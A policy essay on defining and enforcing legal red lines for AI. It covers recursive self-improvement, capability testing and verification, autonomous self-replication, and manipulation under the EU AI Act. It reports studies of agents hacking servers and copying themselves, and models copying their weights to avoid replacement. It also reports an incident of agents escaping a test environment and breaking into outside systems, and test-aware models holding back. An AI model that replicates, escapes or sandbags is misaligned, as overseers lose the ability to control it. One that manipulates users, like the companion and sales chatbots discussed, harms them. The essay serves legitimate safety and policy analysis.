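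The sponsors make a good case for binding rules and perhaps for a pause, but a weaker one for a permanent ban, since a licensing system would also bind companies. The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. In November 2026, Casar proposed starting with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. As Reason points out, the existing bill uses that term once and never defines it. The skinny bill would need to define it.

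### Autonomous self-improvement

AI researchers disagree about whether such a definition is possible. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to interviews about automated AI research, and 25 accepted. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits. Ten were recruited through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations, so the group's answers may not represent the field.

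Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they were divided on red lines. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. This definition covers more than bans, so some supporters of red lines may not have wanted a prohibition.

Three versions of one rule illustrate the researchers' objection that a more concrete line drifts away from the risk behind it:

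1. No AI system may improve itself autonomously.
2. No AI system may complete a cycle of AI research without human approval.
3. No AI system may score above 80 percent on a fixed set of machine-learning tasks.

The first version describes the actual worry, but its scope is unclear. One participant observed that even a compiler, which turns code into machine instructions, can optimise code, so a very broad definition might include it. The second is clearer, but an employee who clicks "approve" on everything would satisfy it. The third is easy to check, but a developer can comply by stopping at 79 percent.

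The fixed tasks might also test the wrong skill. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Tasks with known answers mostly test how well a model carries out ideas. A model could fail the third rule while depending on people for every idea, or pass it while suggesting experiments that doubled a laboratory's pace.

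Most participants also expected a gradual change, in which AI tools first make researchers faster, then take over parts of projects under human direction, and finally run whole projects. A ban at the first stage would cover the coding assistants that programmers use every day, while a ban at the last stage might come too late.

Evaluators can partly measure how much AI accelerates research. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether doubling the pace means AI has "greatly" accelerated research.

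A legal limit can work even if it tracks the danger only loosely. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour ignores the weather and the driver's skill, but it works well enough because the relation between speed and danger stays much the same for decades. With AI, however, a new training method can change the relation between a test score and a danger within months. A legislature could therefore put the general prohibition in a statute and let a regulator update the tests, much as the chemical weapons treaty combines a general prohibition with schedules that can be updated.

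### What a capability test can show

If lawmakers settle on a definition, testers can show that a model has the forbidden capability by getting it to do the forbidden thing in a realistic test. A model's failure to do it is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all 300 independent attempts. A model with a 1 percent success rate would produce that result about once in 20 such tests, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> is roughly 0.05. Testers can therefore be reasonably confident that the success rate is not much above 1 percent, but they can't rule out lower rates. At a rate of 1 percent, 100,000 similar attempts by users would produce about 1,000 successes.

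The calculation also assumes that the testers try as hard as later users will. A model that fails when it has to answer at once may succeed when it can run code, search the web, or make fifty attempts and keep the best. Further training on a few thousand examples can bring out an ability that ordinary questions never revealed. People keep inventing such methods after a model's release, so a test that was thorough in January may miss abilities that users can bring out by December.

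Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in ordinary use. Testers can make tests more realistic and look for signs of this, but a poor result could still mean either that the model lacks the capability or that it is holding back.

A flat ban gives developers a stronger reason to avoid rigorous testing than graduated obligations do. Under graduated obligations, a company that finds a dangerous capability has to pay for more safeguards. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, it would have to remove the capability or give up the model, and its managers would risk prison if it did neither. Liability for recklessness partly addresses this problem, because a court could treat deliberate ignorance as reckless, but someone would have to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

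Which models the ban covers then depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator must prove that a model has the capability, the ban will miss models that nobody has tested hard enough. If the developer must prove that a model lacks it, no developer of a strong general-purpose model could fully do so, and the ban would cover far more than lawmakers intended. A workable law would probably specify the tests, the minimum testing effort and a safety margin, and treat a model that stays below the margin as lawful. The definition would then depend on the tests, so the researchers' objection about concrete lines would apply to it.

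### Substitutes that are easier to measure

Because capabilities are hard to test, lawmakers often regulate something that tends to accompany them. Each substitute in the table is easier to check than the capability, but a rule based on it will cover some systems that lack the capability and miss some that have it.

| Substitute | What it wrongly covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | A very large model for weather forecasting | Efficient models and small specialised ones |
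| Score on a fixed test | A model that has memorised the answers | A model that its developer keeps just below the line |
| Type of training data | Projects that fail or turn out harmless | Abilities learned from ordinary sources |
| Developer's size or spending | Rich companies with safe products | Small teams that adapt someone else's model |

Training computation is the most popular proxy for capability, and an inspector can compare a company's figure with its chips and electricity use. But the amount of computation needed for a given ability changes. If better methods halve that amount every year, a model that takes 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train today will take 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years. An equally capable model would then fall below the bill's threshold.

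Developers can also increase a model's ability without a large training run by letting it work longer on each problem or running many copies at once. They can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which is called distillation. One participant in the interviews by Field and colleagues expected companies to keep their largest models private and sell cheaper distilled ones. A law that counted only the small model's own training would not account for the ability it gained from the large one.

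The Sanders–Casar bill uses the same threshold as the EU AI Act, 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training computation. The Act places extra duties on developers of models above the threshold, while the bill would stop work on those models until the new department was running. GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about twice that much computation, so the pause would cover models well below the current frontier. Because computation is a crude measure of what a model can do, it is safer to use it as a first filter than as the basis for a ban.

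### What outside verification could rest on

Someone other than the developer has to check compliance with any of these rules. One researcher at a leading AI company, interviewed by Field and colleagues, expected verification of red lines on self-improvement to be "a nightmare". Some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. That may be true of a rule against certain algorithms or small experiments, which a few people can run on ordinary computers, but very large training runs are easier to find.

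Only a few companies make the specialised chips used to train advanced AI models, so governments could register the chips, check where they are, and compare a data centre's electricity use with the work its owner has declared. These checks would show roughly how much computation someone had used, but not what a model had learned. To check that, inspectors could take snapshots of a model during training, rerun a small part of the training in a secure facility, and see whether the results matched the company's records.

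*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers for verifying compliance. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Using several layers helps because a cheat would have to defeat all of them. But many of the technologies were not yet ready to use, or nobody had tested them against a determined opponent. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute's policy director was still asking governments to invest in this kind of hardware verification.

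The methods that rely on people need much less preparation. Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a company with access similar to its employees'. They can test models before release and read internal records, which matters because companies may never release some of their strongest systems. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use, and only four expected public release. But a company can withdraw an evaluator's invitation, so a ban would need to give evaluators a legal right of entry.

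Whistleblowers can reveal what a company hides from its evaluators if the law protects them and an authority acts on their reports. They can't report what nobody inside has noticed. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its AI agents had found a way onto the internet and were coordinating to break their restrictions. Investigators later recovered some of the agents' messages. Automatic records that neither the developer nor its models can alter would therefore be a useful addition to whistleblowing.

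A national regulator could start with people and records, because it can demand documents and punish lying. Governments that distrust each other would need the chip-based methods more, but those are the least ready.

### Published model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. A government can order a company to withdraw a model whose weights it has kept private, but once the company has published the weights, a ban comes too late to keep the model out of other people's hands.

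Testing a model before release may not reveal capabilities that emerge later. A developer might test a model carefully, find no forbidden capability and publish the weights in good faith. If someone combined the model with better tools a year later and the capability appeared, the ban would apply to a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

The Sanders–Casar bill would forbid possession of superintelligent systems, and a new department would supervise their destruction. This would give prosecutors a legal basis to act against people who keep copies. Finding those copies would require searching private computers on a scale that few democracies would accept, and American police could not search computers in other countries. Users also shrink, merge and retrain published models, so the authorities could not look only for one known file. They might have to test each modified version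 to learn whether it still had the forbidden ability.

Governments can partly enforce a ban by ordering hosting sites to remove a model and forbidding cloud companies to run it. The largest models need expensive hardware, so these measures could end most commercial use. They would do less to prevent harm that a single user can cause with one copy, and hardware needs fall as people learn to compress models.

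A capability ban on open models has to apply before publication. Testers would need to retrain the model and give it tools, as outsiders will, and leave a margin for methods not yet invented. A generous margin would keep many harmless models unpublished. It would also remove a useful check on the industry, because independent researchers can test a published model without its developer's permission.

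## Autonomous self-replication

Anyone who downloads a published model can run as many copies as their computers allow. In autonomous self-replication, the AI system does this itself, on computers it has obtained and without human approval. A ban could name three different things:

- a system that is able to replicate (a capability ban)
- a system that replicates without permission (a behaviour ban)
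- a person who tells a system to replicate where it has no right to (a use ban)

An AI agent that moves itself to a new server at an engineer's request has the ability to self-replicate but has done nothing wrong. If a criminal sends an agent to spread across other people's computers, the criminal breaks the use ban and the agent's conduct breaks the behaviour ban. If an agent spreads while working on an unrelated task, only the behaviour ban applies, and there is no obvious person to punish.

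*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability, which is whether a system can replicate itself, from propensity, which is whether it tries to at all. In most published tests, researchers measure capability by telling a model to copy itself and seeing whether it succeeds.

### The parts of replication

A working agent needs model weights, software to run them, and a program, often called a harness or scaffold, that turns the model's output into commands on a computer. To replicate, the agent has to complete four stages.

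| Stage | What the system has to do | The same skill in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Get money and a computer powerful enough to run the model | Renting cloud servers for a company |
| Weights | Get hold of its own weights and move them | Transferring a model to another data centre |
| Working copy | Install the software and start the copy | Launching a chatbot service |
| Persistence | Keep the copy running despite faults and attempts to stop it | Making a service restart after a crash |

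Self-replication is mostly ordinary system administration, which companies want AI agents to do for them. The danger comes from taking money, computers or weights without permission, and from resisting the people entitled to shut the system down.

### The Fudan University studies

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two freely available models had already crossed the red line on replication. They gave each model a harness, told it to replicate itself "as a running instance on the local device", and provided no further help. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in nine, and neither refused in any trial. In one failed trial, the system shut down its own model by mistake.

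Five successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24 to 76 percent. The more serious objection is that success did not require the systems to act without permission, or to find or pay for a computer. A copy on a machine that the owner already controls is about as easy to switch off as the original. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark that grades replication by level, counts local copying as self-replication but rates copying to another machine as much more complex and more relevant to risk. The Fudan team had also seen a system copy itself between two networked computers in preliminary work, but for safety the team ran the main trials on a single isolated machine.

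Pan, Dai and colleagues then tested 32 systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). To succeed, a system had to create a separate, running copy with the same functions as the original, on a device it had access to. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. Success rates rose from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) to 70 percent for one with 123 billion. The smaller model can run on a personal computer.

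The researchers mostly chose models with downloadable weights, because a copy of an agent that relies on a company's server would stop working if the company shut that server down. A legal definition of self-replication should require copies to be independent of any such server.

These studies showed that by 2024 models could move their files and start a working copy. They showed much less about whether models could acquire resources or survive a determined attempt to shut them down. Yet the Beijing red line rules out systems that are merely able to copy themselves without human approval and help, so, read literally, it would have prohibited models that people could already run at home.

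### RepliBench and the *International AI Safety Report*

The UK AI Security Institute's benchmark, RepliBench, covers more of the process but tests the parts separately. Its tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on a set of 11 tasks, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 percent.

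The leading models did best at simplified tasks that involved getting money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves and keeping their access. A system in the real world would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 percent chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would have about a 13 percent chance of completing all four.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing identity checks to rent cloud computers. It also found that a large gap remained between laboratory demonstrations and robust persistence. But the replication results it presented came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

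### Tests from May and October 2026

Air and colleagues, working with Palisade Research, combined the stages in one test. They told each agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a full copy of a model there and get it running. The table shows the share of runs that produced a working copy. The middle column excludes runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
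|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The middle column better indicates what the models can do, while the last column better indicates how they behaved when asked. The refusals were too inconsistent to be a dependable barrier.

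The Claude and GPT agents installed a Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights and so could not copy themselves. The Qwen agents copied themselves, and some of the copies made more. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction.

This is much stronger evidence than the Fudan trials, but the servers lacked the defences companies normally use, and the researchers told the agents where to find them. Each server also had the expensive chips needed to run the model. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with such chips would probably be the main obstacle on the real internet.

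A self-replicating system that can run on cheaper devices could spread to many more machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested this kind of replication at Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In simplified tests, GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole replication process. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models kept improving at their past rate, they would catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and replicators that spread across devices such as television boxes might follow soon after.

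Zhou and Freeman expect that such a replicator might take days to double in number. With a doubling time of three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month if it found enough suitable devices, and closing a single data centre would not stop the spread.

Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps from the tests. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports a further objection from critics, that the experiments did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. This objection is strong by the Fudan standard, because devices that depend on a model elsewhere stop being a threat when someone shuts that model down. The forecast about small models is therefore less certain than the result from Palisade,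 where the copies ran independently.

### Replication that nobody requested

Evidence that systems replicate without being told to is weaker. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests by December 2025. However, in experiments that Air and colleagues review, some models tried to copy their weights when told they would be replaced, and more than half of the models in another study tried to replicate under operational pressure. The Fudan researchers also reported cases in which a system doing an unrelated task learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself.

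The results show that a ban covering only people who order replication would be too narrow. They don't show how often the behaviour would happen in normal use, because researchers designed these situations to provoke it.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Agents running on the models escaped the environment, broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to the unreleased model and describes it as an unintended result of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

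*OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) used the language of rebellion, as did many headlines. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, disagreed, saying in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the agent had done what it was asked to do and that "its way out of it was to cheat". Woodward's description fits OpenAI's account better, but it is not very reassuring, because an agent can escape without wanting to.

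OpenAI's technical report presents the incident as an escape and an intrusion, and none of the report's headings refers to copied weights or new copies on outside computers. This doesn't completely rule out copying, but the incident was apparently not self-replication and is poor evidence that a model has replicated outside a test. It is better evidence that agents can leave a test environment and enter other computers without permission, which a replicating system would also have to do.

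### Applying the four premises

Unapproved replication meets most of the conditions for a flat ban: irreversible harm, little lawful value, a clear and checkable line between what is banned and what is allowed, and unreliable case-by-case review.

The harm from self-replication could be irreversible because someone would have to find and disable every copy. Whether it would be catastrophic depends on what the copies did. A thousand copies that only used electricity would be an expensive nuisance, while a thousand that attacked hospitals could kill people. Nobody could be sure in advance what the copies would do, or that they would keep doing the same thing.

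Replication without permission has almost no lawful use. A company that wants more copies can approve them, and researchers who want to study replication can rent the computers, as the Palisade team did. The ban would require them to keep a record of the approval.

Whether copying was permitted is also a clearer test than whether a system is "dangerous" or "too autonomous", but breaches may be hard to detect. Replication leaves traces, such as large file transfers and unusual chip use, though routine AI work leaves similar ones. In the Palisade tests, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. Case-by-case review would therefore usually come too late, and nobody would apply for review of copying they had not planned.

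A ban on the capability would work much less well. The ability to replicate is largely the ability to run servers, and developers have no known way to remove one and keep the other. The ban would also come too late for models that people have already downloaded and that can replicate in simple conditions. Requirements to test and contain models would work better, although companies have loosened the ones they set for themselves. Anthropic's scaling policy once made autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped that trigger. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer holds up releases.

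### Liability when nobody gave the order

A behaviour ban has to hold a person or company responsible, because a fine has no effect on software. Criminal law is a poor starting point because laws against breaking into computers usually require intent. If an agent breaks in and nobody intended it to, there may be no one to convict.

Lawmakers could instead punish carelessness, but the authority would have to prove that a company's precautions were inadequate, and the company would hold most of the evidence. The Beijing scientists wanted developers to prove safety in advance. Such proof helps the authority decide whether to approve a release, but it doesn't determine who is liable if a convincing demonstration turns out to be wrong.

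Strict liability, which applies even to someone who took care, avoids this problem. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay, although he had not been careless himself, because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. An AI agent with internet access resembles the reservoir in this respect, and whoever runs it is usually best placed to limit where it can go.

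Strict liability is too harsh a basis for prison, however. It also has to distinguish the person who runs the agent from the company that made it and from the owner of a computer where a copy turns up, who is normally a victim. A clause could deal with these points as follows:

> 1. No AI system may move its own weights to a computer, or start a copy of itself or another AI system there to continue its task, unless (a) the person entitled to control the computer allows it, and (b) the system's operator has approved it in advance and set limits on the number, location and lifetime of the copies.
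> 2. The operator is whoever put the system to work and controlled its access to computers and accounts. If the system breaks paragraph 1, the operator is liable to a fine even if nobody ordered or foresaw the copying. The same operator is responsible for any further copies those copies make.
> 3. A company that supplied the system commercially shares this liability if the system exceeded limits the operator had set.
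> 4. Anyone who orders copying that breaks paragraph 1, or recklessly allows it, commits a crime.
> 5. An operator who discovers such a copy must report it within 24 hours and take all reasonable steps to shut it down.

The clause applies during testing and internal use as well as after release. It would therefore have to be placed outside the EU AI Act's current research exemption, or that exemption would have to be amended.

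### A worm-like agent

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Suppose someone downloads a model and uses it as a worm, instructing it to break into servers and install copies of itself. The servers' owners have not allowed this, so the system breaks paragraph 1, and the person who released it commits a crime under paragraph 4. That person is still responsible for the tenth generation of copies, even if they have never heard of the computers those copies run on.

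The clause still applies if the agent installs a different model to carry on its work, as the Claude agents did in the Palisade test. Otherwise an agent could avoid the ban by launching a successor instead of an exact copy. But if the hacked machines only carry out commands from a model running elsewhere, there is no copy, and the case falls under ordinary computer crime law.

Suppose instead that a company gives an agent a harmless programming task and the agent copies itself to other machines to finish faster. The company pays a fine, but its employees face prosecution only if they were reckless, for example by ignoring the agent's earlier attempts to leave its test environment. This version gives companies a reason to restrict an agent's credentials and network access even when they don't expect trouble.

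The clause is weakest against an attacker who is anonymous or in a country that won't cooperate. A fine does little to deter someone with no assets. Convicting the attacker does not stop the copies, so cloud companies and network operators would need the legal power, and probably a duty, to shut them down.

### An approved backup

A rule against any copying without human assistance would forbid some lawful maintenance. For example, a hospital group might use an agent to maintain its AI system. An engineer instructs the agent to copy the weights to a second data centre every night and to start a replacement there if the main system fails. The hospital group controls both sites and has limited the agent to one replacement, which must stop when the main system returns. The agent does all the work, and no human monitors it at the time.

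One night the second data centre is full, so the agent uses the hospital group's account to rent a server from another provider and starts the replacement there. Patients benefit and no one complains, but the location is outside the approved limits, so the hospital group has broken the law.

This is a drawback of a flat ban. A court could allow an exception for emergencies in which self-replication is useful, but an agent trying to continue a task could nearly always find something that looked like an emergency. It would be better to still treat these cases as breaches and let authorities impose a token fine when the operator reports promptly and nobody is harmed. The hospital group can also approve a backup provider in advance.

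### Helper copies on the owner's account

A programmer asks an agent to check a large program for errors. The agent starts 20 helpers on her cloud account, gives each a part of the program and shuts them down when they finish. She is entitled to use the servers, so the remaining question is whether she approved the helpers.

If a user's settings allow the agent up to 20 helpers until the task ends, she has set limits on copying. If she only gave the agent her password, she has set no limits, and the clause makes the copying unlawful. The clause would therefore prohibit a common and mostly harmless way of working. Suppliers could easily fix this by including default limits that users see and accept before the agent starts.

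The limit has to apply to the total number of helpers across all generations. If each of 20 helpers could start 20 more, and each of those another 20, the programmer would have 8,420 helpers after three rounds. If she sets a total limit of 20 and the agent exceeds it, she is still liable as the operator, but the supplier shares the liability because its product didn't keep to her limit. For private customers, lawmakers might reasonably make the supplier pay the whole fine, since these customers can't inspect the model and have little control over it beyond the settings.

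Helpers may also run on the supplier's servers without a new copy of the weights. These are easier to stop because the supplier can cut them off centrally. The clause still covers them because each is a new running copy, but a lawmaker concerned only with loss of control could exempt helpers that the supplier can shut down immediately. The exemption would have to end if a helper moved to a computer outside the supplier's control.

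## Manipulation

Of the three test cases, only manipulation is already on the EU's list of prohibited AI practices, in points (a) and (b) of Article 5 of the AI Act. Both points apply only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely, so a system can manipulate people and still be lawful.

### Manipulative techniques under point (a)

An authority that wants to enforce point (a) has to establish all of the following:

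1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
3. It does this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
4. The person therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

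The Act does not define the techniques, but the European Commission explains them in its guidelines. A subliminal technique works outside conscious awareness, like an image shown too briefly to notice. A purposefully manipulative one exploits biases or weaknesses in a way that undermines free choice, for example by playing background sounds that make users anxious. A deceptive one presents false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. A technique can still count if the person notices it but cannot resist it.

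Although the ban uses the word "purposefully", it covers manipulation that a system learned from its training data, or because people rewarded manipulative answers during training. Incidental manipulation does not count if the provider took suitable precautions. A chatbot's ordinary factual errors usually do not count either, provided that the company warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive fields such as health and elections.

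The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques and intended distortion, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Lawmakers added manipulative and deceptive techniques, along with the words "or the effect", so authorities don't have to prove that a company intended the distortion.

To meet the second and third elements, the technique must be capable of substantially reducing an average person's ability to understand the options, their risks and the system's own influence on the choice. If a system tailors its manipulation to one individual, the authority may consider that individual instead of the average person.

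Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Encouraging someone to harm themselves is serious enough to qualify, but causing a bruise is not. The guidelines also mention wider harm to society, but the effects on individuals must still be significant in each case.

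The authority must also show a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. It cannot hold a provider responsible for harm from outside causes that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen, such as a user's depression after events in their private life.

### Vulnerable groups under point (b)

Point (b) applies when a system uses any technique to exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The authority does not have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because people with these vulnerabilities are often less able to protect themselves.

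The protected groups include children, older people, people in extreme poverty and, in some cases, people who are temporarily unemployed or deep in debt. Loneliness does not qualify someone for this protection, since anyone can be lonely, so a system that exploits lonely adults can usually violate only point (a). One of the European Commission's examples is a toy that offers children virtual praise for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. The guidelines recommend precaution when the effects on such groups are uncertain.

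### The line between persuasion and manipulation

Neither ban covers lawful persuasion. In the Commission's view, persuaders are open about their aim, give accurate information and leave people able to weigh it, while manipulators usually work covertly and benefit at the other person's expense. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, even when AI personalises it. Consent also matters, so a language course may use subliminal techniques on students who know about them and agree.

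Whether a chatbot is manipulating users often depends on facts they cannot see. Two bookshop chatbots might recommend the same novel in the same words, one because it suits the reader and the other because the publisher secretly paid for the recommendation. To tell them apart, an authority would have to read the chatbots' instructions.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes "process harm" from "outcome harm". All manipulation does process harm, because it undermines a person's reasoning, but it does outcome harm only if the resulting belief or behaviour is bad for someone. Article 5 prohibits manipulation only when significant outcome harm occurs or is likely.

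### Experiments on AI persuasion

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. In the average condition, the conversations moved opinions 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. For a model optimised in every way the researchers tested, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. After a month, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

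The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Personalising the arguments added less than one point. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

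Article 5 is about behaviour, which changes in opinion may not predict well. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI persuaded participants to sign real petitions and donate to charity. The researchers found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour.

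In most studies, researchers pay people to have a persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

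After eight weeks, the hidden campaign had shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On support for a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden campaign had an effect of about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, compared with about 21 points for the open conversation. The hidden campaign had few opportunities to persuade, because the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations and 40 percent of the targeted users never encountered it.

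Commercial persuasion had much larger effects in Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). The researchers randomly marked a fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from it.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Share of people who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% |
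| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

The labels made no statistically significant difference. Fewer than a quarter of the people who talked to the persuading chatbot without labels noticed any bias. The chatbots succeeded most when they added caveats about the other books or described them flatly, and they seldom made outright false claims. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share of participants who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points, so most of those who had wanted the book still wanted it.

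### Whether the experiments show manipulation

The political experiments of 2025 mostly show persuasion, since the models' arguments relied on facts. Some of the inaccurate claims might count as deceptive, though the experiment with invented facts suggests that something other than deception changed people's minds. The hidden instructions in the basic income study are closer to manipulation but had little effect. The bookshop study comes closest to point (a), because the chatbot had a hidden goal, described the alternatives unfairly and changed a real choice, although choosing the wrong e-book is not significant harm.

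To test manipulative tactics, Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India discuss public policy, money or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or, in a control group, read information cards. On policy, 30.3 percent of the model's answers contained tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8 percent when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions often changed beliefs and behaviour about equally, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change. An authority therefore cannot assume that a system using more manipulative tactics has more influence.

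No ethical experiment could demonstrate every element of point (a), because researchers must not cause their participants significant harm. Direct evidence of such harm will have to come from real victims or companies' own data.

### Three systems under the law

The table shows how each element applies to a companion chatbot that keeps a distressed teenager talking, a sales agent that its owner has trained to maximise purchases, and a political chatbot with small effects on a large audience.

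| Element | Companion chatbot | Sales agent | Political chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Probably met: emotional pressure | Met if it hides its bias or misleads | Probably met: hidden instructions to persuade |
| Material distortion | Met: she stays for hours | Probably met | Doubtful: the influence is minor |
| Impaired ability to decide | Probably met; not required under point (b) | Met if it conceals relevant facts | Doubtful |
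| Decision not otherwise taken | Easy to show for one evening | Easy to show for customers as a group | True of very few users |
| Significant harm | Likely | Depends on the product | Probably not met |
| Vulnerable group, for point (b) | Met: she is a child | Only if it exploits, say, debt | Usually not met |
| Likely result | Unlawful | Lawful for books, perhaps not for loans | Lawful under Article 5 |

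Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion app that she is unhappy and cannot sleep. The provider trained the chatbot to keep users talking, and it has learned to answer each goodbye with a plea to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) includes one such message, "I exist solely for you". The girl stays up most nights, sees less of her friends and begins to harm herself.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* tested in controlled conversations whether such messages kept people talking after they had meant to leave. The researchers also checked whether guilt, anger or enjoyment explained the extra time, because someone who stays for fun may not have been manipulated.

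Proving that the messages caused the self-harm is much harder. Suppose 4 percent of distressed teenagers on the app would harm themselves in a given year without the messages, and 5 percent do so with them. Four out of five of those who harm themselves would have done so anyway, and nobody can tell which ones they are. An experiment would need nearly 7,000 teenagers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and no ethics committee would approve it.

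The authority needs to show only that harm was reasonably likely. The girl told the chatbot that she was unhappy, so the provider cannot easily argue that her distress was an outside cause it could not have foreseen. The best further evidence would be the provider's own comparisons of different versions of the chatbot. A friendly and engaging companion chatbot is lawful unless it is likely to cause unhealthy dependency or other serious harm.

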